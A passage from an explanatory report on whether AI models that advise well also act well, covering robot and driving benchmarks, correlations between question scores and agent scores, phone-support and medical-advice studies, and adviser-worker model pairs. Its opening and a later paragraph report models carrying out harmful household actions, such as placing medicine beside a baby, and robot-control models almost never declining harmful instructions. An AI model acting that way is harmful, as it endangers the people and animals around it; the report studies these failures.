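Chang and colleagues also looked at the short thoughts the models wrote as they worked. In 49% of the harmful episodes, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In another 26%, it mentioned one of them but showed no sign of seeing a danger. In 16%, it noticed a danger and went ahead, and in 9% it misread the scene. These figures are only suggestive, because the models wrote each thought after choosing the actions and may have left out things they had noticed.

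Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, had noticed a danger in 68% of its harmful episodes. It sometimes guarded against the wrong danger, for example by taking care not to touch a baby while placing medicine beside it.

Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings lowered the average rate of harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. Asking the models to reason briefly before acting made almost no difference.

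### One action or a whole plan

Judging a scene involves one decision, while a household task can involve dozens. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) compared how well nine models judged single actions with how safely they planned whole tasks, such as boiling a potato. The models received a full text description of the kitchen, and a simulator carried out their plans.

Qwen3-32B was the most accurate at classifying single actions as safe or unsafe, with 92.6% correct. But even with its best prompt, only 31% of its plans both completed the task and avoided every hazard. Gemini 3 Pro classified 88.2% of actions correctly, and 78% of its plans met both criteria, the best planning result.

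Despite this drop, the models may have planned as carefully as they judged. Each task contained 12 potential hazards on average. A planner with an independent 92% chance of avoiding each hazard would avoid all 12 only 37% of the time (0.92¹²). Qwen3-32B's plans were free of hazards 28% of the time without safety advice and about 51% of the time with safety examples and guidelines. These figures are roughly what we would expect if it applied the same judgement to each hazard. Many of its plans also failed for ordinary reasons, such as not finishing the task.

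Models that scored higher at judging mostly also scored higher at planning. Using each model's best prompt, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.65, or about 0.88 without Qwen3-32B. That is much higher than in the robot-arm scenes, perhaps because writing a plan from a complete description is still close to giving advice. The models in this study also varied more in general ability, which makes them easier to rank consistently.

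Prompts had a large effect here too. Farag and colleagues raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate of safe and successful plans from 36% to 78% by adding examples of safe plans, written guidelines and a step in which the model checked its own plan.

### Turning a model that answers into one that moves

In the experiments described so far, the models chose actions in words or through simple commands. A vision-language-action model controls the robot more directly. Developers usually start with a vision-language model and train it further on recordings of robot arms at work, until it produces arm movements instead of sentences. If the models that answer questions best also made the best controllers, developers could choose which model to start with from published test scores.

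In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine open models. They gave each model the same small component for producing movements, trained them all the same way, and tested them in three simulated environments. Calvin measures how many of five consecutive tasks the robot completes, while SimplerEnv and Libero measure the share of tasks it completes.

| Starting model | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv | Libero |
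|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Kosmos-2 | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

The correlation between a model's general score and its control performance was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on Libero. Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine models, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv.

Nine models are too few to show that better answers go with worse control, and both negative correlations could easily be chance. Even the strong result on Calvin may depend heavily on which models were in the sample. All six Qwen models beat the other three on Calvin, but the smallest of the six did best. The general scores are also rough, because Zhang and colleagues had to approximate them for the three non-Qwen models.

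Earlier training on images and text still helped. When Zhang and colleagues trained one of the Qwen models from random starting values instead, its Calvin score fell from 3.86 to 1.38. So a controller benefits a lot from starting with a model that can answer questions, but a model that scores higher on those questions doesn't reliably make a better controller.

Zhang and colleagues gave models extra training on questions about robots rather than general ones, for example about distances between objects or the direction in which an arm would move next. None of the seven kinds of extra training they tried improved control. One set of questions improved a model's score on that set's own test by 60%, but the controller built from that model did slightly worse on Calvin (3.76 instead of 3.86).

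The main cause seems to be how the models process images. When Zhang and colleagues kept the image-processing part of the models fixed during robot training, performance fell sharply. They then let that part change while training a model to predict a robot's movements from real photographs, and fixed it afterwards. This raised success on SimplerEnv from 27.6% to 45.7%. A model can apparently describe a spoon correctly as left of a cup without extracting the finer detail that a robot arm needs to pick up the spoon.

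### Reaching for the right object

*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures choosing the right object separately from handling it. In 50 simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, it records whether the gripper came close to the correct object (which it calls the model's intention), whether the gripper grasped that object, and whether the robot completed the task.

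The best controller tested was a version of π0, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. It approached the correct object 89.5% of the time, grasped it 66.7% of the time and completed the task 48.9% of the time. For another model, Magma, the rates were 85.4%, 46.5% and 21.6%.

A fall from one stage to the next was inevitable, because a robot can't normally complete such a task without approaching and grasping the object. Approaching an object is also weak evidence of intention, especially when the scene contains only two. Fang and colleagues inferred intention from movement, so their results don't measure how well the models would have answered questions about the tasks.

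Most of these robots went to the right place and then failed to grasp or place the object. Changing only where the object had to go could change the success rate for grasping it by as much as 40 percentage points. A tester therefore can't measure a robot's grasping once and assume that it will work equally well in every plan.

With harder instructions, π0 often chose the wrong object too. It approached the correct object only 55% of the time when the instruction described the object indirectly and the scene contained a misleading alternative, such as an orange near the carton of orange juice that the robot was supposed to move. Fang and colleagues asked PaliGemma, the model from which π0 was built, simple questions about the instructions and objects, and found that it understood them fairly well. Some of that understanding seems to be lost, or at least go unused, once developers train the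 model to produce movements.

This kind of training can also make a model more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Among the models Chang and colleagues tested, the eight vision-language-action models almost never declined an instruction, because nothing in their training taught them to. For one model, π0.5, extra practice on harmless tasks raised the completion rate on safe tasks from 19% to 39% and the rate of harm from 19% to 35%.

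### Why copying a driver is not the same as driving well

Tests of self-driving systems often score how closely a planned path matches what a human driver did. The usual measure is displacement error, the average distance between the planned and recorded positions over the next few seconds:

displacement error = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T,

where d_t is the distance between the two positions at time step t. A lower error means a closer copy of the human driver, but not necessarily better driving.

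The error doesn't account for direction. A path that ends two metres further along the lane than the recorded one can have the same error as a path that ends two metres to the side, on the pavement.

Another problem is that there is often more than one good choice. Suppose half of human drivers pass an obstacle 1.5 metres to its left and the other half pass 1.5 metres to its right. Alongside the obstacle, a system that always passes 1.5 metres to the left matches half the drivers exactly and is 3 metres from the others, so its average error is 1.5 metres. A system that drives straight into the obstacle is 1.5 metres from every driver, so it has the same average error.

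Like other open-loop tests, this one misses errors that compound. Most driving is also uneventful, so a system can score well on average by staying in its lane at a steady speed, even if it handles rare emergencies badly.

A safety-aware score avoids some of these problems by checking what would happen if the car followed the planned path. NAVSIM, the benchmark described earlier, uses such a score, though the score is still open-loop. Its original version multiplies a term for avoiding collisions and a term for staying on the road by a weighted average of other qualities, such as progress and comfort. A path that leaves the road therefore scores zero, however close it is to the recorded one, and a safe path can score well even if the human driver took a different one.

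Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared open-loop scores with closed-loop driving for eight methods. Displacement error was only weakly related to driving quality (rank correlation ρ = −0.36, p = 0.43). Lower error tended to go with better driving, but if the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still occur by chance 43% of the time. A safety-aware open-loop score tracked driving quality much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Both scores are open-loop, so the choice of score can matter more than the kind of test.

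Eight methods are too few to establish much more than that. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.5 for displacement error, and from about 0.5 to 0.98 for the safety-aware score. Displacement error might therefore be a fairly good predictor, and the safety-aware score only a moderate one. The closed-loop results also come from a simulator, which differs from real roads.

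Even if the true correlation were 0.90, the open-loop score could still rank similar methods in the wrong order. It could swap first with second, third with fourth, and so on through all eight methods, and the rank correlation would still be 0.90. A developer could use such a score to discard the weakest methods, but would need closed-loop tests to choose between the best two.

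## Do models that answer better also act better?

A company that wants a model to do work usually has to shortlist a few from dozens, based on little besides published test scores. Those scores are useful for making the shortlist if models that answer better also act better. The evidence from robots and driving was mixed, but there is much more data on language models because developers publish results from tests of both answering and acting.

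### One factor behind most tests

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed in 1904 to "general intelligence". Language models show the same pattern more strongly. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the eight tests that enough models had taken, scores on every pair were positively correlated.

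Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. On five tests of knowledge, science, maths and programming, this sum accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models. The usual figure for people is 40–60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a similar method on 156 models and ten tests and found that a single factor accounted for 75%.

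The general factor seems to extend to acting. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reduced models' scores on standard tests to a few such weighted sums, which predicted overall scores on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. Those models are long outdated, but newer data suggest the same. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding.

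In a related analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main factor gave similar weights to GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (0.30), and SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software (0.23). A model that is strong on that factor will tend to do well on both. (Epoch AI filled in missing scores with estimates based on similar models, which may have made the pattern look tidier than it is.)

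### Forecasting agent scores from 100 questions

The best evidence that a model's answers can predict its actions comes from PACE, a forecasting method by Song and colleagues. They used 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and four agent benchmarks. They also had the models' results on 44,238 items from 19 ordinary tests, ranging from logic puzzles to short programming problems.

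1. Set one model aside and use only the other 13.
2. For each item, calculate the rank correlation between the 13 models' scores on it and their scores on the agent benchmark.
3. Select 100 items in two groups. One group contains the items with the strongest correlations. The other also favours items that reflect the main differences between models across the whole pool.
4. For each group, fit a formula that turns a model's item scores into a forecast of its agent score. An agent benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, so its score is partly luck. To allow for this, fit the formula to many versions of the score, each based on a random resample of the tasks.
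5. Apply both formulas to the model that was set aside, take a weighted average of the two forecasts, and compare it with the model's true score.

Song and colleagues repeated this, setting aside each of the 14 models in turn. They used a separate formula, fitted to the same items, to forecast which of two models would do better.

| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs ordered correctly |
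|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (the same, with images) | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose bugs) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

These results are impressive because the 14 models were all fairly strong and came out within about a year of each other, which made them harder to tell apart than a mix of strong and weak models. The 100 questions also cost roughly a hundredth as much as an agent evaluation, and a full run of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $600. The savings are especially useful to a developer who wants to compare many partly trained versions of a model.

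The small forecast errors are less impressive than the rankings. Song and colleagues also tried lasso, a common statistical method that selects the items and fits the formula in one step. On SWE-bench Verified, lasso ranked the held-out models little better than chance (a correlation of 0.15), yet its forecasts were off by only 2.8 points on average. The models' scores must have been close together, so almost any sensible guess would have had a small error.

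Lasso's results also show how easily forecasts can look more accurate than they are with only 14 models. When Lasso was fitted to all 14, its forecasts ranked them almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.99 over the four benchmarks. For models left out of the fitting, the correlation was 0.46. With so many items and so few models, some items will match the agent scores by luck. Across 13 models, an item unrelated to acting still has nearly a 1% chance of a rank correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative. Even if none of the 44,238 items were related to acting, a few hundred would be expected to correlate that strongly.

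This affects PACE much less (its correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.81), but PACE is still sensitive to changes in its method. Without the resampling in step 4, its rank correlation on SWE-bench Verified was 0.39 instead of 0.67.

For SWE-bench Verified, 63 of the 100 items PACE selected came from visual puzzles and questions about web pages, although the benchmark involves only text and code. Song and colleagues explain that these items separate the strongest models, whereas most of the models can already do the programming questions. Some items may also have been selected by chance. PACE also ignores the sign of the correlation, so it can select a question that better agents tend to get wrong as readily as one they tend to get right. It is therefore good evidence that a model's answers help predict how it will act, but that is a weaker claim than that models that answer better also act better.

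### Where the agreement breaks down

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared models' published scores on five general tests with their scores on four agent benchmarks, which covered software repair, terminal use, and customer service for a shop and an airline. Most of the correlations were negative. Six models that scored between 86% and 88% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, had scores spanning 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark. Although GLM-4.5 scored below 80% on school maths problems and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 scored above 92%, all three were about equally good at fixing software.

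This comparison involved at most 12 models, and fewer where scores were missing, so the negative signs probably mean little. A more basic problem is that the general scores belong to base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. The agent scores belong to the finished versions. Training between those two stages can greatly improve a model's agent skills, so the comparison doesn't show whether finished models that answer better also act better.

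To predict agent skill at this early stage, Qin and colleagues turned records of successful agent work into test questions. In some, the model sees a task and the first few steps of a solution, then picks the best plan for the next step from several options. In others, it writes the next command or picks the patch that fixes a bug. Scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

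So even a multiple-choice test can predict agent skill if the choices resemble the ones an agent faces. The comparison with the general tests isn't quite fair, though, because several models were missing from it. Some of the questions also came from the same collection of software bugs as SWE-bench Verified.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, report that a narrower skill, handling long documents, correlated only weakly with performance as an agent, even though agents have to keep track of long records of their own work. They gave ten models three long-document tests and then ran them on General AgentBench, which mixes search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks and makes the tools for every kind of task available at once. The one exception was a moderate correlation between one of the long-document tests and the reasoning tasks, which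 themselves consist of calculations from long documents.

Their unusual measure compares the size of the gap between each pair of models on each test and ignores which model was ahead. If one model led by 20 points on documents and trailed by 20 as an agent, the measure would count that as agreement. An ordinary correlation, calculated from the published averages, is 0.46. With ten models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8, and leaving out just GPT-5 reduces the correlation to 0.21.

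The correlation also depends on how the agents are set up. When Li and colleagues ran the same tasks with only the relevant tools available, the correlation was 0.69. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models on long documents, accounts for some of the difference. Its average agent score fell from 44% to 32% when it had all the tools, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 48% to 45%. Gemini led Claude by 20 points on the document tests, so choosing between them on those scores would have meant choosing the worse agent.

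*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports a similar figure, a correlation of 0.45 between models' scores on a general "Intelligence Index" and their average performance on six agent benchmarks. The index therefore accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how well the models acted.

### How a wide range of models produces a correlation

Part of the disagreement comes down to which models are in the sample. Here are eight invented ones.

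| Invented model | Questions answered correctly | Agent tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 18% |
| C | 50% | 31% |
| D | 60% | 38% |
| E | 88% | 62% |
| F | 89% | 70% |
| G | 90% | 58% |
| H | 91% | 66% |

Across all eight models, the two columns have a correlation of 0.99 and a rank correlation of 0.88. The question scores order 25 of the 28 pairs of models correctly (89%). Among the top four models, both correlations are exactly zero, and the question scores order three of the six pairs correctly, which is no better than chance.

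Statisticians call this range restriction. The top four models have the same scores in both calculations, but the large differences between weak and strong models dominate the first, and the second leaves them out. The realistic candidates for someone choosing a model today are E to H. Among these, G has a slightly better question score than F, but its task completion rate is 12 points lower.

Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Krakauer also notes that later models tend to be better at everything, which inflates correlations between tests.

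Krakauer split the models by release date. Among those released from March 2023 to March 2024, the main factor accounted for 92% of the variation on four tests. Among those released after September 2024, it accounted for only 64%, but there were just four models in that group. With so few, the main factor would account for around 60% even if the four tests were unrelated. The 64% is therefore no evidence that a general factor has survived among recent models, and only weak evidence that it has gone.

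### Questions that still separate strong models

Range restriction can't be the only explanation, since PACE worked reasonably well on 14 strong models. The questions also matter. Most of the models Qin and colleagues compared scored between 80% and 90% on MMLU and the school maths problems, while their scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from around 20% to over 60%. When models score that close together on a test, a few ambiguous questions or a different prompt can change their order.

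An overall MMLU score also gives equal weight to every question, including the many that all strong models get right. PACE keeps only questions on which the models still differ. The studies are therefore compatible, because a general test's overall score can be nearly useless for ranking strong agents even if some of its questions help to rank them. A company that compares overall scores is doing what Qin and colleagues did, and shouldn't expect PACE's accuracy.

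Another reason for the disagreement is that developers train models specifically for agent work. Besides the general factor, Epoch AI found a weaker one with positive weights on agent benchmarks, such as operating a computer or doing office work in a simulated company, and negative weights on video questions, visual physics and very hard maths. The five models that scored highest on this factor were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest, which is why it is called "Claudiness". Models with the same general ability can apparently differ in whether they are better at acting or at maths.

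This second factor was only borderline significant, but it fits a later finding in Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). The shortfall in maths had shrunk to less than a point on Epoch AI's scale by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one factor dominates. A single underlying ability may improve everything at once, in which case good answers would be a fairly dependable sign of good actions. Or developers may work on many unrelated skills at the same time because customers want all of them. Scores would look much the same either way, but in the second case the link between answering and acting depends on how companies currently spend their money, and a developer that put all its effort into agents, or none, would break it. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as a bit of evidence for the second explanation.

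Song and colleagues acknowledge that PACE may be less accurate for a model whose design or training differs a lot from the 14 it was fitted to, and they recommend refitting it regularly. They also point out that a developer who knew the 100 questions could raise a model's forecast by training it on them, without making the model a better agent.

### From a ranking to a failure rate

A shop with a perfect ranking of models for its kind of work would know which one to try first, but not whether that model is good enough to issue refunds by itself. The best model could fail on one refund in a hundred or one in three and still rank first.

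A forecast of the score, such as PACE provides, is more useful than a ranking but still too coarse for a system that moves money with nobody watching. PACE's average error is about 4 points, so if it forecast a success rate of 95%, the true rate could easily be 91% or 99%. The model might then fail on nine refunds in a hundred or on one. That difference is tolerable when choosing between two models for an assistant's job, but with unsupervised refunds it could determine whether the shop can use the model at all.

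The forecast is also for average performance on a benchmark, and all the agents ran in one harness, OpenHands. The shop has its own tools and rules, and its refunds may be much easier or harder than the average benchmark task.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) gets closer to what the shop needs, by predicting the chance that a given agent will succeed at a given coding task. It builds on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In the simplest version, each agent has an ability a, each task has a difficulty d, and

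chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)).

An agent succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and 73% of the time when its ability is one point higher. *Agent psychometrics* bases its predictions about an agent on both the model and the harness.

However, it predicts how hard a task is from the task's description, the existing code, the tests that a solution must pass and the correct solution, which nobody has for a software problem that is still open. A shop is in a better position with refunds, because it can run the model in a copy of its system on cases that its clerks have already settled and count the failures.

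## When is acting easier than advising?

In most of the experiments so far, models did worse when they had to act than when they gave advice. But advising can be harder when the person taking the advice has to do part of the work. Suppose a customer's phone has lost its data connection. A support agent that can operate the phone turns off airplane mode, checks the signal and moves on to the next possible cause. An agent that can only talk has to get the customer to find the setting, change it and report correctly what happened.

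*τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares these two situations. It extends *τ-bench* to a phone company's support desk. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, including one that enables roaming on a line. The customer, played by GPT-4.1, has another 30 tools for a simulated phone, such as one that switches airplane mode on or off. A program combines several faults to build each task and afterwards checks whether the phone works.

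Two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, attempted 114 of these tasks under three conditions:

- **Guiding:** The customer holds the phone's tools, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair.
- **Working alone:** The agent controls all 43 tools and receives a written ticket instead of a conversation.
- **Guiding with the plan supplied:** The customer holds the phone's tools again, but the agent receives the full sequence of correct tool calls, including the customer's.

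GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks when it had to guide the customer and about 52% when it worked alone, a difference of 18 percentage points. For o4-mini, the figures were 42% and about 67%, a difference of 25 points.

Both models guided the customer more successfully when they had the plan, and o4-mini improved more. Some of their failures at guiding therefore happened because they couldn't work out the repair. That fits their results with no customer involved, where they failed a third to a half of the tasks.

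The advantage of working alone over guiding a customer was 30 to 40 points on short tasks and less than 20 on long ones. With a customer, both models scored close to zero on tasks of more than seven actions, so the gap there could be no larger than their scores working alone. The smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that guiding gets relatively easier as tasks grow. For example, a drop from 15% to zero is fewer points than a drop from 80% to 45%, but it is a loss of the whole score instead of less than half.

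### Is it the conversation or the controls?

The two main conditions differ in other ways besides who operates the phone. The solo agent gets a ticket that states what is wrong and what would count as success, while the guiding agent has to find this out by asking. The guiding agent also does more than advise, because it still makes the changes on the company's side.

Mistakes by the simulated customer may also explain some of the failures. Reviewers read 50 of the phone-support conversations and found that the customer had made a mistake in eight. In three of those, the mistake made the task impossible. That 6% rate is too low to explain a gap of 18 or 25 points by itself. The agents also did better when the simulated customer was a patient office administrator than when it was a retired librarian who knew little about phones.

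*RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 pairings of models and harnesses on 101 tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a computer. In one version, the agent received complete instructions at the start, as with a ticket. In the other, a scripted user revealed them gradually, corrected the agent and changed some requirements along the way. The agent did all the work in both versions, and overall success rates barely differed. So a model that has to learn the details through conversation need not do worse if it does the work itself. This suggests that the gap in phone support came more from the customer's control of the phone than from the missing ticket, although the tasks are very different and the models are newer.

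Newer models have also nearly eliminated the gap on the phone-support tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, the model solves 98.9% of them with the customer involved. OpenAI gives no score for GPT-5.4 working alone, but even a perfect score would be only 1.1 points higher. However, the customer in this test is a language model, and real people are harder to guide.

### Medical advice to the public

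Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran an Oxford-led randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, to test how much of a model's knowledge reaches the person who asks for it. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

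Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
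| Model mentioned a relevant condition to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used these models chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. They named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, worse than the control group.

The table shows that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full description, but about 69% of the time in conversation. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and in nine of those the participant never supplied them. Participants then left about half of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct.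 Of the conditions that participants listed, 39% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The "model alone" results don't measure action, because the model only answered questions about a well-organized written case. A model that could book appointments for patients would still have to find out their symptoms. The 95% figure may also overstate the models' accuracy, since naming any one relevant condition was enough and a longer list has more chances of including one. The level-of-care question doesn't have this problem, and the loss on it was much smaller. For Llama 3, the loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

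These models are from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But higher scores on medical questions wouldn't show that they are. Bean and colleagues also tested the three models on medical licensing exam questions that matched the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenarios.

### Simulated people are easier to advise

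Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants. They also did well in different scenarios than people did.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in the original *τ-bench* customer-service tasks, which involve a shop and an airline. Simulated customers were more cooperative than these people. They gave all their details at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, which inflated the agent's success rate. The study did not include the phone-support tasks, whose simulated customer makes fewer errors than the other simulated customers. Still, GPT-5.4's 98.9% success rate on those tasks probably overestimates how often it could talk a real customer through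 a repair.

An adviser may also fail to use what it can see. *DigitalCoach* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) recorded experts teaching beginners to use programs such as Excel and Blender, then tested models as coaches. Learners coached by a model completed fewer steps of the task and retained fewer skills. The models mostly gave direct instructions and offered fewer explanations and error diagnoses than the human coaches.

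In one test, models had to produce a coach's next remark, and another model rated how similar it was to the expert's actual remark, from 1 to 100. Images of the learner's screen made almost no difference to GPT-5.4, which scored 32.4 with them and 31.8 without. Yet the same model can work from screenshots when it operates the computer itself. OpenAI reports that it completes 75.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer, compared with 72.4% for people. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differ and the earlier conversation may contain most of the information needed to guess the expert's next remark. But an agent that clicks the wrong button immediately sees an unexpected screen and has to deal with it before continuing, whereas a coach can keep giving instructions to a learner who got lost three steps ago.

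### When one model advises another

Researchers can also separate planning from execution by assigning them to different parties. *SeeAct*, a 2024 web-agent project, had people carry out a model's plans for tasks on websites.

In some newer systems, a cheap model does the work and a stronger model advises it from time to time. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same tasks both as the adviser and as the model doing the work. As the adviser, it saw the work so far and recommended next steps to the weaker Gemini 3 Flash, up to four times per task. The table gives success rates on software repair, work in a command-line terminal, and the phone-support tasks from *τ²-bench*.

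| Arrangement | Software repair | Terminal work | Phone support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model works alone | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| Stronger model advises at random moments | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| Stronger model advises at well-chosen moments | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| Stronger model does the work | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% |

Advice helped in every column, but the stronger model always achieved more by doing the work itself. The last two rows differ by 14, 17 and 5 points. These differences are somewhat uncertain because each test had only 40 or 50 tasks, run three times. Advising cost less than half as much as having the stronger model do everything.

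A small program picked the "well-chosen moments", having learned from earlier runs when a consultation tends to help. When the system's coordinating model decided instead, it asked for advice an average of only 0.41 times per software task, and the success rate was 29.3%. When the system asked at every opportunity, up to ten times per task, the success rate reached about 55%, so more frequent advice could make up for poor timing.

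In software repair, an AI judge attributed 58% of the remaining failures, about 45 of the 150 runs, mainly to the weaker model ignoring advice. People checked a sample of these classifications. If all 45 runs had succeeded, the pair would have solved 78% of the tasks, well above the 62% that the stronger model solved by itself, so following the advice probably wouldn't have fixed all of them. In phone support, the weaker model ignored less than 7% of the advice.

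### Is the better worker the better adviser?

A stronger model can be a worse adviser than a weaker one with the right training. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to advise an agent partway through a task, and rewarded it based only on whether the agent then succeeded. The tasks were questions that required facts from several passages. The table shows how often three agents answered correctly with different advisers.

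| Who does the work | No adviser | Kimi K3 advises | Untrained Qwen3-4B advises | Trained Qwen3-4B advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 23.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 30.2% | 34.4% | 51.0% |

Kimi K3, a much larger model, did the work far better than Qwen3-4B. But its advice was less useful than the trained Qwen3-4B's to all three agents, including Kimi K3 itself. Kimi K3 even did worse with its own advice than with no advice.

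Part of the small adviser's success may come from practice on this kind of question. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-4B to answer the questions instead of giving advice, it reached 49.7%. They don't report how well the trained adviser would answer the questions itself. The agents also had little room for text, which may have held back the larger models. When the agents had to search Wikipedia instead of a short list of passages, the trained adviser helped much less, adding 1 to 11 points.

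Advice also has to suit the model that receives it. On a set of research questions, Qwen3-4B tended to stop before it had enough evidence, and gained most when the adviser told it what to search for. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer, and gained most when the adviser told it to stop. The same adviser can also help an agent with one kind of work and harm it with another. Advice from Kimi K3 raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 50% to 60% in a simulated shop, but lowered it from 74% to 63% at a simulated airline.

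An adviser can help without being able to do the job itself if it knows something the worker tends to miss. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) trained a small model to advise a financial research agent before each question, based on the agent's past failures. The agent could ignore the advice, but its score on a public test rose from 52.9% to 56.6%. The company that makes the agent ran the study. In a simulated online shop, similar advice raised a small model's success rate from 3.8% to 23.2%, partly by spelling out which size and colour buttons to click.

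### Why the gap can go either way

For a single step, the comparison between acting and advising can be written as a product. Let c be the chance that the model picks the right step when it has the right facts. Somebody also has to gather those facts, with a chance g of getting them right, and somebody has to carry out the step, with a chance d of doing it properly. The chance that the step succeeds is then

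c × g × d.

If c is the same in both roles, the role with the larger g × d is easier. The numbers below are invented.

| Task | Model gathers facts and acts | Person gathers facts and acts | Easier role for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a customer's phone settings | 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96 | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 | Acting |
| Tidying a kitchen with a robot arm | 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67 | 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96 | Advising |
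| Refunding a duplicate charge | 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.97 | Advising |

In the refund example, the clerk has the complete file open. If the model instead had to get the same facts from an impatient customer over the phone, advising could easily become harder than acting.

The formula leaves out what happens after a mistake. A model that acts can see at once that the signal hasn't come back and try something else, which raises the share of errors it repairs (the r in the earlier recovery formula). An adviser can do this only if the person returns with an accurate report. But the person may also notice a bad recommendation and not follow it. The value of c isn't always the same in both roles either, since models sometimes fail to act on what they know.

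A model may therefore score higher at acting than at advising on one job and lower on another, so a company can't measure the gap on one job and apply it to the next. A shop might find that its model scores 30 points lower when it issues refunds than when it advises a clerk. The shop couldn't then predict how well the model would operate customers' phones by subtracting 30 points from its score for talking customers through phone repairs, because the model might do better when it operates the phones itself.

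## What does a record of good advice prove about readiness to act?

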